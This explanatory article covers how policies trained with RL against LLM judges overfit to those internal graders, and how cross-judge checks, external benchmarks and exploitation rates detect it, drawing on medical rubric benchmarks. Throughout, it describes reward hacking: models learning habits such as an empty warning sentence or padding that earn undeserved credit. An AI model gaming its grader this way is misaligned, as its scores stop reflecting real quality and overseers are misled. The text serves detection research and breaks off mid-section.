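# Cross-judge validation of language model evaluations and overfitting to internal graders

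## What is an internal grader, and how can a model overfit to one?

A language model that scores another model's answers is called a judge (some papers write "grader" or "verifier"). A judge is an internal grader if the developer uses its scores to train a model or to choose between versions of it. In cross-judge validation, a developer who has measured an improvement with one judge has other judges score the same answers to check whether the improvement still appears in their scores.

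When training raises a model's scores from an internal grader, the model may be giving better answers, or it may have learned to produce features that this particular grader overrates. A rise that comes from such features is overfitting to the internal grader, and a developer who looks only at that grader's scores cannot tell it from progress. Much of the evidence on the problem comes from medical dialogue, where a fluent answer that leaves out one warning can do harm.

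### Scoring without an answer key

Some tasks can be graded without a judge. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model from the Korean company NAVER that was trained on exam questions with known answers. A short program compares the model's final answer with the reference answer, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. A consultation has no reference answer to match. If someone writes that a headache has lasted three days, one good reply might begin by asking questions and another by listing the symptoms that call for a hospital visit. A reply can also be poor because it omits something important, even if every sentence in it is correct.

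Developers get round this with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, each of which a judge marks as met or not met. The judge then answers much narrower questions than whether a reply is good, such as whether it tells the user to call an ambulance, and a person can check the answers afterwards.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025, applies this idea to 5,000 conversations, each ending with a user message that the tested model must answer. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, notes that a language-model pipeline generated most of the conversations. Physicians then wrote a rubric for each one. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians took part and that the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a port of the benchmark to the UK AI Security Institute's testing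 software, lists 39% of the criteria under completeness, 33% under accuracy, and the rest under context awareness, communication quality and instruction following.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does the grading, and its grades agree with physicians' about as well as physicians agree with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) still lists the benchmark among the company's measures of progress, along with a newer companion called HealthBench Professional.

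Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive points go with things that a good answer should do, negative points with faults. The score of one answer is

score = (total points of the criteria met, negative ones included) ÷ (sum of all positive points)

An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative ones scores 1, and a bad enough answer scores below 0. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reprints a case in which a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient whose joint bleed will not stop. The answer mentioned giving fluids (+7) but never told the clinician to call for help. That omission forfeited a criterion worth +10 and met a negative criterion worth −10. The four criteria shown include 25 positive points, so the answer scores −3/25, or −0.12.

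The HealthBench result is the average score over all conversations, but users of the benchmark treat negative scores differently. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* and Inspect Evals clip only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. Ravichandran and colleagues clip each answer's score, so negative scores become 0, which can raise the average but not lower it.

In an invented example, a user writes that a headache has lasted three days and ibuprofen is not helping much, and asks whether to take more. The model answers: "This is a tension headache. You can add paracetamol to the ibuprofen, but stay within the daily limit on each packet. If it hasn't gone in a few days, see your doctor."

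| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care, such as a stiff neck, confusion or sudden severe pain | +9 | not met | 0 |
| Tells the user to stay within the maximum daily dose | +7 | met | +7 |
| Asks how much ibuprofen the user has taken, and about other illnesses and medicines | +6 | not met | 0 |
| Advises seeing a doctor if the headache lasts | +5 | met | +5 |
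| Uses plain language | +3 | met | +3 |
| States a cause as certain without grounds for it | −6 | met | −6 |

The answer's points add up to 9. The positive criteria are worth 30 points in total, so the score is 9/30, or 0.30. If the answer had begun "This may be a tension headache", the negative criterion would not have applied and the score would have been 15/30, or 0.50.

Any capable model can act as the judge, and the choice somewhat affects the scores. Using the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as judge, Inspect Evals reported a score of 0.32 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same as OpenAI had published, but 0.22 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with OpenAI's 0.16. The judge is the obvious difference between the two sets of results, but there may be others.

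### One round of training

Developers also train models with the kind of arithmetic that HealthBench uses to test them. The model being trained is called the policy. The score from its internal grader is called the proxy score because it stands in for answer quality, which the developer cannot measure directly. NAVER's developers, for example, started from Google's open model Gemma-4-31B-IT and trained it for consultations, with Gemma-4-31B-IT itself as the judge.

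Internal graders tend to be cheaper, weaker models because they have to grade every answer at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used a stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much, for occasional checks.

A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers (16 in the experiments of Yang and colleagues), and the judge scores each one. The algorithm calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. A cap limits the size of each change, and NAVER's version adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting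 model. Training repeats this process for hundreds of steps, with many prompts in each step.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the headache question. Answer A is the one above. Answer B is the same except that it says "may be". Answer C adds a closing sentence to A, "Keep an eye out for any warning signs." Answer D adds a list of the actual warning signs to B. Suppose also that the judge has one small fault, which is that it accepts C's closing sentence as meeting the criterion on warning signs, although it lists none.

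| Answer | Score from the faulty judge | Advantage | Score from an exact judge | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: false certainty | 0.30 | −1.39 | 0.30 | −0.86 |
| B: hedged | 0.50 | −0.28 | 0.50 | +0.12 |
| C: false certainty, empty warning | 0.60 | +0.28 | 0.30 | −0.86 |
| D: hedged, real warning signs | 0.80 | +1.39 | 0.80 | +1.59 |

The mistaken verdict makes C more probable, including its false certainty. It also makes B less probable, although B is the better answer and the judge marked it correctly, because C has raised the group average above B's score. More answers in the next group will contain the empty sentence. Once nearly every answer contains it, the nine points no longer separate answers that list the warning signs from answers that only mention them, and training stops favouring those that list them.

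The policy doesn't need to represent the judge for this to happen, because selection among random variations is enough. A habit spreads faster when the criterion that rewards it recurs across prompts. Yang and colleagues point out that many rubrics contain generic items such as "well-organized", so a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary earns those points wherever they appear, whatever the summary contains.

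### Judge, rubric and test prompts

The empty sentence raises the score because the judge makes a mistake. A policy can also score too well because the rubric leaves something out, or because the developer has tuned the policy to a particular set of prompts. All three raise the score, but fixing one doesn't fix the others.

Judges' mistakes follow a few patterns. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 53,447 verdicts in which a training judge credited a criterion that three stronger judges all rejected. In 36.0% of these verdicts, the criterion had several parts and the answer supplied only some. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer left unstated, such as a missing reason or a claim the judge could infer from context. In the remaining 29.4%, the answer addressed the right topic or offered a related idea but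 didn't make the required claim. The invented warning sentence fits this last pattern.

A rubric can fail even when the judge applies each criterion correctly, because physicians can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it might be long-winded, misleading or slightly false. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted rubric items by what the judge has to check, and found that 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench goes to the presence of something, against 22.5% for correctness and the absence of unwanted content combined. A longer answer therefore has more chances to earn points, and the scoring formula does not penalise length unless a criterion does.

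NAVER's developers saw how strong this effect can be when they compared two ways of turning the same kind of rubric into a reward. In one run, the judge marked each criterion separately and the reward was the weighted sum; in the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single overall rating. By step 200, the policy trained on the sum met 89.6% of the positive criteria, against 72.9% for the other, and its answers had grown to about twice the length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* suggests that an overall rating stops rising once further details no longer change the judge's general verdict, whereas a sum keeps rising with each one. The developers chose the overall rating. The longer answers were not necessarily worse, since some of the extra criteria may have been worth the extra reading, but the rubric contains little that would show whether they were.

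A model can overfit to the test prompts even when the judge and the rubric are sound. If a developer compares many versions of a model on the same 1,000 prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be partly due to luck. The risk is larger when the developer also uses test results to revise the training data. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, the developers of another medical model, Cura 1T, used feedback from HealthBench both to refine their training data and to choose between versions. An external benchmark has prompts and scoring rules that are independent of the model's training, so HealthBench is no longer one for Cura 1T.

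Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that shows how much luck can matter. If the measured score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances V and N, then a version's expected true lead over the average is its measured lead multiplied by V/(V + N). When V and N are equal, half of the measured lead is, on average, due to noise.

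### Overoptimization of reward models

Noise of this kind makes true gains smaller than measured gains, but under the formula, a higher measured score still always goes with higher expected true quality. Gao and colleagues found that in practice, true quality can fall as the measured score rises.

Their proxy was a reward model, a language model fine-tuned to output a number predicting which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human preferences to track quality throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score "gold". They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimized a policy against each of these proxies while recording the proxy and gold scores. They optimized by reinforcement learning and also by best-of-n sampling,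 which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

Simple curves fit the results. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved. Then

gold score = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

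gold score = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α governs the early gains and β governs the damage that grows with distance. Both take different values for the two methods. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this curve using data with n up to 1,000, then found that it also held for n up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so more optimization was possible before quality fell. Somewhat surprisingly, a larger policy did not overoptimize more than a small one. Penalizing distance from the initial policy had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

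Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Suppose that longer answers were always better in that data. The proxy learns to give longer answers higher scores, and it keeps doing so even when the policy's answers are so long that more text no longer helps. The researchers had seen policies in other experiments produce very long answers when a short one would have been preferable.

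The gold standard in this experiment was itself a model, so the curves show how a proxy diverges from the scorer it imitates, not how far that scorer departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Even so, the same rise and fall has appeared in other settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes it in methods that train on preferences directly, without a reward model, and Yang and colleagues found it with rubric scores when they had a stronger judge regrade a policy's answers during training.

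## What can a second judge or an external benchmark show?

A policy can overfit to the judge, the rubric or the prompts, so a developer who doubts a gain can change one of these and keep the other two fixed. The part that changes determines which kind of overfitting the check can expose.

| Check | What stays the same | What it can expose | What it cannot expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New judge | Prompts, answers, rubric | Mistakes that only the internal grader makes | Faults the rubric leaves out; tuning to the prompts; mistakes both judges make |
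| No rubric | Prompts, answers, judge | Faults the rubric leaves out | Tuning to the prompts; the judge's own tastes and blind spots |
| New prompts and rubrics | Judge | Tuning to the old prompts or to items peculiar to the old rubrics | Mistakes the judge makes on any prompt |
| External benchmark with its own judge | Only the model | Overfitting of all three kinds, but not which kind | Faults that both sets of rubrics leave out or both judges miss |
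| Human experts | Prompts and answers | Judges' mistakes, and the rubric's gaps if the experts may look beyond it | Tuning to the prompts, unless the experts see new ones |

When only the judge changes, any difference in score must come from the verdicts. *Health-SCORE* (2026), a paper on rubrics for health questions, uses two judges to compare GPT-5 off the shelf with GPT-5 using the paper's rubric method on HealthBench. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the score for context awareness rose from 0.225 to 0.497. With OpenAI's o3, it rose from 0.223 to 0.491. On the other four groups of criteria, the gains under the two judges differed by about 0.01 at most. A quirk of GPT-4.1 therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but a preference shared by OpenAI's models could, since OpenAI made GPT-5 and both judges.

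A second judge helps little if no criterion in the rubric covers the error. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single clinical errors into otherwise unchanged answers and scored both versions with the same rubric and judge. The scores often stayed the same, in one case even when the altered dose was a hundred times too high. In a separate experiment, the choice of judge mattered a lot under a generic rubric but much less under a specific one, which gives the judge the facts to look for. Agreement between two judges under a very specific rubric may therefore show only that both can follow it.

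Mahmoud and colleagues looked for faults outside the rubric by having the same three judges compare the trained policy's answers with the starting model's, once with the rubric and once without. If the preference reverses, the cause is the rubric, not the choice of judges. The judges' own preferences still affect the comparison without a rubric, so a reversal doesn't prove that the rubric was wrong.

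Testing on new prompts with the same judge is the weakest check on that judge's mistakes, because a habit that earns the policy undeserved points on one prompt often earns them on others. In Yang and colleagues' work, the training judge's scores kept rising on HealthBench-Hard, whose prompts the policy had never trained on, after the stronger judge's scores had begun to fall.

An external benchmark with its own judge changes the prompts, rubrics and judge used in training all at once. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, scored their medical policies every 50 training steps on the same 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as judge. A disappointing result on such a test doesn't show which of the three the policy had overfitted to, and it may only mean that the benchmark measures something else. A good result is also limited as evidence, because HealthBench, like the training rubrics,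 gives most of its weight to things an answer should contain, so padding could raise both scores.

Human experts can grade the answers themselves or check a judge's verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges' verdicts with about 3,200 expert verdicts each in medicine and science. The three outside judges matched the experts better than GPT-4o-mini, the weaker training judge, did. However, the answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the comparison shows that these judges can apply a rubric, but not that they graded the trained policies' answers correctly.

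Cross-judge validation differs from k-fold cross-validation, despite the similar name. In k-fold cross-validation, a developer splits the data into k parts and trains k models, each on all parts but one, then tests each model on the part left out of its training. The average result estimates how well the training procedure works on new data of the same kind. In cross-judge validation, the developer usually trains one model with one judge, then has it scored by whichever other judge models are available. Because these outside judges are not a random sample of judges, their average score doesn't estimate how a new judge would score the model.

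### Comparing gains under two judges

Suppose a model goes from 40 to 70 under the internal grader and from 35 to 45 under an outside judge. The gains are 30 and 10 points. The 20-point difference is fake improvement if the outside judge makes no mistakes, but if it does make mistakes, other explanations also fit these four scores. For simplicity, assume all criteria are positive and carry equal weight, so a score is the percentage of criteria the judge marks as met.

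| Situation | Criteria truly met | Internal grader's mistakes | Outside judge's mistakes | Fake part of the 30-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak outside judge | 40% → 70% | None | Misses 45% of met criteria and credits 22% of unmet ones, before and after training | 0 points |
| Exact outside judge | 35% → 45% | Credits 8% of unmet criteria before training, 45% after | None | 20 points |
| Both judges exploited | 35% → 30% | Credits 8% of unmet criteria before training, 57% after | Credits no unmet criteria before training, 21% after | 35 points |

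The weak judge turns a true gain of 30 points into one of 10 without treating the two versions differently. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives the general rule for yes-or-no verdicts. If a judge is equally accurate on both versions, then

measured gain = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gain

Sensitivity is the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met, and specificity is the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. The factor is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which for the weak judge is 0.55 + 0.78 − 1, or about a third.

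Some real judges are about as poor as the weak judge in the table, which would give the right verdict between 60% and 70% of the time. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested candidate training judges, the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed with the majority of their three outside judges on 61.9% of medical criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, agreed on 92.1%. If the outside judge is about as good as GPT-OSS-120B, poor accuracy alone cannot shrink a gain to a third of its size. The 20-point difference is then a serious warning that at least one judge's accuracy has changed, but it doesn't measure how much of the improvement is fake.

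Judges that give marks on a scale can also differ in how strict they are and how much of the scale they use. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian exam essays on a 1,000-point scale. Their correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the average marks of the strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points. If a judge is equally strict at every level of quality, its strictness lowers both scores by the same amount and doesn't change the gain. But a judge that uses less of the scale would tend to show a smaller gain for the same improvement. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that one model may use all five values of a five-point scale while another uses only three.

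A clear lead can hold when the judge changes. *MedPsy* (Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues, 2026) used three judges to compare candidates for the teacher model whose answers its medical models would learn from. On HealthBench, the chosen candidate led the other two by 6 to 12 points under all three judges.

### Offsets between judges

*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), a project to build fully open medical models, found that the difference between two judges' scores isn't a fixed amount that a developer can subtract to compare them directly. The project graded HealthBench with Google's Gemma-4-31B instead of GPT-4.1. OpenAI had also published scores for one of the models it graded, gpt-oss-120b.

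| Judge | All 5,000 conversations | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's figures) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations. Consensus covers 3,671 conversations but counts only 34 general criteria, which recur across prompts. Gemma scored the model 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 did on the full benchmark, 11.6 higher on Hard and 6.4 lower on Consensus. Gemma was more lenient on criteria written for a single conversation and stricter on the general ones. Subtracting 6.9 points from Gemma's scores would leave the Hard score 4.7 points too high and move the Consensus score from 6.4 to 13.3 points too low.

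OpenAI and the MeditronFO team generated their answers separately, so part of the difference in scores could come from the answers themselves. The team argues against this because its answers, written at low reasoning effort, outscored even OpenAI's high-effort answers on the full benchmark and on Hard. That argument is reasonable but indirect. The comparison between Gemma and Qwen is cleaner because both graded the same answers, and the offset still varied from 5.9 points on Consensus to 15.8 on Hard. Qwen's higher scores also fit the findings of Mahmoud and colleagues, who found that in 37.1% of its medical verdicts, Qwen credited a criterion that most of their outside judges rejected.

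A judge that agrees with physicians can still score a model differently from another judge. On the consensus criteria, Gemma agreed with individual physicians slightly better than they agreed with one another (0.698 against 0.672, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet it scored the model 6.4 points lower than GPT-4.1 did on the same criteria. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues therefore compare models only under a single judge.

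### Following both scores through training

A developer learns more by scoring several checkpoints, which are saved versions of the policy from different points in training. The invented example might have looked like this:

| Training step | 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal grader | 40 | 56 | 65 | 70 |
| Outside judge | 35 | 47 | 51 | 45 |

The outside judge's score is modestly higher in the last column than in the first. The columns between them show that it had been higher still before falling by 6 points, while the internal grader's score kept rising.

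An outside judge that is stricter by a constant amount cannot explain the fall in its score. If its score is true quality Q plus a fixed bias b, the change between steps 400 and 600 is (Q₆₀₀ + b) − (Q₄₀₀ + b) = Q₆₀₀ − Q₄₀₀, so the bias cancels. A compressed scale could make the fall look smaller but could not turn a rise into a fall. If both judges' scores increase with true quality, the scores must rise and fall together, however strict either judge is. Yang and colleagues, who scored their policies with both judges every 20 steps, therefore treat diverging curves as the sign of overfitting and don't interpret the size of the gap. The internal grader is more likely to be the one that has stopped tracking quality, since training has been selecting answers that exploit its mistakes.

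The fall has to be larger than the noise. For gpt-oss-120b's score on the 1,000 Hard conversations, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues give a 95% interval of a little over 2 points either way. A 6-point fall on a test of that size is hard to attribute to chance, but a 1-point fall would mean little. But if the developer releases the step-400 version because the outside judge scored it highest, that judge has become an internal grader, and its score of 51 is probably slightly too high.

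The argument also assumes that the bias is the same for every kind of criterion, which the MeditronFO figures give reason to doubt. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), a study of judges for coding and customer-service agents, shows algebraically that a judge with unchanging error rates can still get the direction of a change wrong if it is less accurate on the tasks that the new version gains than on those it loses. Suppose that out of 100 criteria a policy newly meets 12 on completeness and no longer meets 8 on accuracy, a true gain of 4. If Schultzberg's factor is 0.9 for both kinds, the measured gain is 3.6. If it is 0.5 for completeness and 0.9 for accuracy, the measured change is 6 − 7.2, a loss of 1.2. The two curves diverge although neither judge has changed its behaviour. Plotting completeness and accuracy separately would reveal this.

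### When the judge's errors change with the policy

A more serious problem is that the outside judge's error rates may change as the policy's answers change. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that diverging curves cannot rule this out. They also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly credited and how the answers had changed, and both analyses suggested that template-like answers were the cause.

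A small change in a judge's accuracy can make a real improvement look like a loss. In an example by Schultzberg, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and a new version truly improves by 2 points, to 65%. If the judge's sensitivity is 3 percentage points lower on the new version's answers, the measured score falls by 0.25 points. Adding test prompts makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the error.

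Li measured such changes in practice. Three judges assessed code patches that 35 agents had written for 250 software issues, with the projects' own tests as the reference. Among patches that failed the tests, the judges accepted those from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the less capable half, after allowing for differences in the issues. An outside judge with this tendency would become more lenient as a policy improved, which could hide a later decline but would not create the appearance of one. Judges can also err in the other direction. In Li's customer-service data, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalized a procedural habit that the official scoring ignored. A policy that picked up such a habit during training would score lower with that judge even if its answers were otherwise as good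 as before.

Judge error rates measured once, on an early version's answers, may not reliably correct the scores of later versions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that a correction can fail when the answers used to estimate it differ from those under test. Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that applying one correction to two models can reverse the comparison between them. When Li corrected the scores of new coding agents with error rates from their predecessors, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 points to 19.5.

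*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that such failures can occur even when the prompts are identical, because a new policy writes different kinds of answers. It recommends collecting trusted labels for a sample of each policy's current answers and testing whether the corrected scores are right on average. If they aren't, the developer has to recalibrate the judge for that policy or make no claim about the policy's absolute score.

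## What happens when trained models are scored by judges they never trained against?

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how a judge's mistakes build up while a policy trains against it. They did four training runs, two on medical prompts and two on science prompts, with rubrics from a public collection called RubricHub. The two runs in each domain differed only in the judge. One used a weak judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Every run started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and trained it with GRPO for about 475 steps.

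Three outside judges (OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) then scored the policy's answers to 300 evaluation prompts at successive checkpoints. They used the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training judge.

Under the weak medical judge, the training score kept climbing until late in the run, but the panel's consensus score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and then fell to 0.360 by step 450. In science, the panel's score rose from 0.302 to 0.357 over the same 250 steps and ended at 0.353. With the strong judge, the panel's score peaked near the end of training in both domains. Training against the weak judge therefore improved the policy as measured by the rubric, and most of that gain lasted, although judges working without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. After about step 250, further training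 with the weak judge raised only that judge's own score.

### The exploitation rate

An average score doesn't show where the late gains came from, so the researchers looked at single criteria. Their exploitation rate is the share of newly earned credit that the outside judges reject. The calculation has four steps:

1. The policy answers the same prompts at two successive checkpoints.
2. The training judge marks every criterion for both sets of answers.
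3. The researchers keep the newly credited criteria, which the training judge marked as not met at the earlier checkpoint and as met at the later one.
4. The three outside judges mark those criteria on the later answers. A credit counts as wrong only if all three say "not met".

exploitation rate = (newly credited criteria that all three outside judges reject) ÷ (all newly credited criteria)

Here is an invented example for the headache question:

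| Criterion | Training judge, earlier | Training judge, later | Outside judges who accept it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | not met | met | 0 of 3 | wrong credit |
| Asks how much ibuprofen the user has taken | not met | met | 3 of 3 | accepted |
| Explains why daily painkillers can make headaches worse | not met | met | 0 of 3 | wrong credit |
| Suggests rest, fluids and a headache diary | not met | met | 1 of 3 | disputed, so not counted as wrong |
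| Says when to call an ambulance | not met | met | 3 of 3 | accepted |
| Stays within the maximum daily dose | met | met | 3 of 3 | not new, so left out |
| Uses plain language | met | not met | 2 of 3 | lost, so left out |

Five criteria are newly credited and two of those credits are wrong, so the exploitation rate is 2/5, or 40%. If two rejections were enough to count a credit as wrong, the disputed criterion would also count and the rate would be 60%.

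During training with the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that no outside judge would have credited rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

A rising rate need not mean rising exploitation. Suppose random errors by the judge produce 10 wrong new credits between any two checkpoints, while the number of correct ones falls from 15 to 5 because the policy has already learned the easy things. The rate rises from 40% to 67%, although the policy exploits nothing. However, random errors remove credit about as often as they grant it, so they wouldn't raise the judge's score. In the weak medical run, that score kept rising while the panel's fell, which means wrong credits were accumulating. The rate also leaves out criteria that the policy used to meet and no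 longer does, which is another reason to read it together with the two scores.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak medical run with 14B- and 32B-parameter versions of the policy. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points, so small size doesn't explain the result. The panel's score peaked at step 200 for the 14B policy, but for the 32B policy it was highest at step 400, where training stopped. The share of wrong credits therefore grew in the 32B run without a fall in the panel's score, and it's unclear whether a longer run would have produced one.

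### Accuracy before and during training

The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria when grading the untrained model's answers. It wrongly credited 10.3% and wrongly rejected 6.8%.

It is tempting to set the 10.3% directly beside the 39% and the 65%, but the denominators differ. The 10.3% is a share of all criteria, most of which the untrained model didn't meet, whereas the exploitation rate is a share of credits. Suppose that the panel would credit 30 of every 100 criteria, which is roughly what its scores for the untrained model suggest. The weak medical judge would then credit 30 − 6.8 + 10.3 = 33.5 of them, and 10.3 of those credits, or 31%, would be wrong. The same estimate for all four runs gives:

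| Training judge and domain | Wrongly credited before training, share of all criteria | Estimated share of credits that were wrong before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | 31% | 39% rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 44% | 63% rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 15% | 15% to 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 17% | 19% to 28% |

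These estimates are rough, but the pattern is clear enough. They count a credit as wrong when two outside judges reject it, which is a looser rule than the one used for the exploitation rate. The strong judge's new credits were wrong about as often as its accuracy on ordinary answers would suggest, or somewhat more often. For the weak medical judge, accuracy on ordinary answers predicted the error rate fairly well at the start of the run, but by the end its new credits were wrong about twice as often as that accuracy would suggest.

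This can happen even if the judge never changes. A judge might accept the empty sentence from the headache example, "Keep an eye out for any warning signs", as a list of warning signs nine times in ten. If one in a hundred of the untrained model's answers contains the sentence, the judge gives about one wrong verdict per hundred answers because of it. If training spreads the sentence to ninety answers in a hundred, the judge gives 81. An accuracy test on the untrained model's answers would barely have shown the fault.

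Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, ran experiments on mathematics problems using judges with known weaknesses. A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted which weaknesses a policy would exploit. A much better predictor was how often the policy already produced a given trick, multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. To assess a judge, a developer therefore also has to look at the policy that will train against it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of imperfect graders and likewise concluded that accuracy measured before training is a poor predictor of robustness during training.

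### What the weak judge wrongly credited

Nearly all the wrong credits that the researchers collected fit the patterns described earlier: incomplete answers to criteria with several parts, unstated content, and loose matches. Each pattern has two forms. The criteria and answers in this table are invented:

| Pattern | Criterion | What the answer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Several parts, one missing | Tells the user to stop ibuprofen and to see a doctor the same day | "Stop taking ibuprofen." |
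| Several items, too few given | Names at least three warning signs | Two warning signs |
| Claim left to the reader to infer | States that the user must not drive after taking the tablet | "Take it easy at home today." |
| Claim without its reason | Advises against daily painkillers because they can make headaches worse | "Try not to take painkillers every day." |
| Related idea instead of the required one | Recommends a blood pressure check | Recommends a blood test |
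| Right topic, no definite claim | Gives the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen | "Be careful with the dose." |

A stricter prompt would probably not have stopped the judge, GPT-4o-mini, from giving credit to incomplete answers. Its instructions already required it to mark a criterion as not met if any part was missing, except for lists that only give examples, and it credited partial answers anyway.

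Two models sorted the wrong credits into patterns. For each one, GPT-5.4 read all four judges' explanations and wrote a sentence on why the training judge had failed, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, assigned that sentence to a pattern. GPT-5.4 had already denied credit for each of these criteria as a panel member, and its instructions presupposed that the training judge was at fault. The patterns therefore plausibly describe how the judges differ, but they are not independent evidence that the panel was right.

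### The HealthBench check

The panel used the training rubrics, so its scores don't measure whether the policy improved by any other standard. HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as judge, provides a separate standard.

| Training step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 250 | 350 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge: panel's consensus score | 0.246 | 0.332 | 0.365 | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.360 |
| Weak judge: HealthBench | 0.214 | 0.255 | 0.293 | 0.291 | 0.285 | 0.277 |
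| Strong judge: HealthBench | 0.214 | 0.266 | 0.303 | 0.307 | 0.319 | 0.316 |

The run trained against the weak judge reached its highest HealthBench score at step 200, then lost about a fifth of its gain. The run trained against the strong judge peaked at step 350 and lost almost nothing. The weak-judge run fell by 1.5 points on 1,000 conversations, and chance could account for much of that. The decline is more convincing because every later checkpoint scored below the peak, and because the panel's score, which used different prompts and rubrics, began to fall in the same stretch of training. The gap of nearly 4 points between the two runs at step 450 is harder to attribute to the choice of conversations, since both runs answered the same ones.

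### A signal that needs no outside judge

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, which they call the self-internalization gap, that uses only the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, the policy receives a prompt together with its rubric and writes an answer. The researchers then calculate how probable that answer is for the same policy in two situations, with the rubric in its instructions and without it:

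gap = ℓ(answer, given the prompt alone) − ℓ(answer, given the prompt and the rubric)

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the answer, averaged over the answer's tokens (word fragments). The result is then averaged over prompts. The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answer with the rubric in view. For example, if ℓ is −0.4 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.5. If training makes the policy more likely to produce rubric-satisfying answers even when it doesn't see the rubric, ℓ without the rubric might rise to −0.6 and the gap to −0.2. If training teaches the policy habits that only raise the judge's score, its answers without the rubric may not get any closer to the ones it writes with the rubric, and the gap stops rising.

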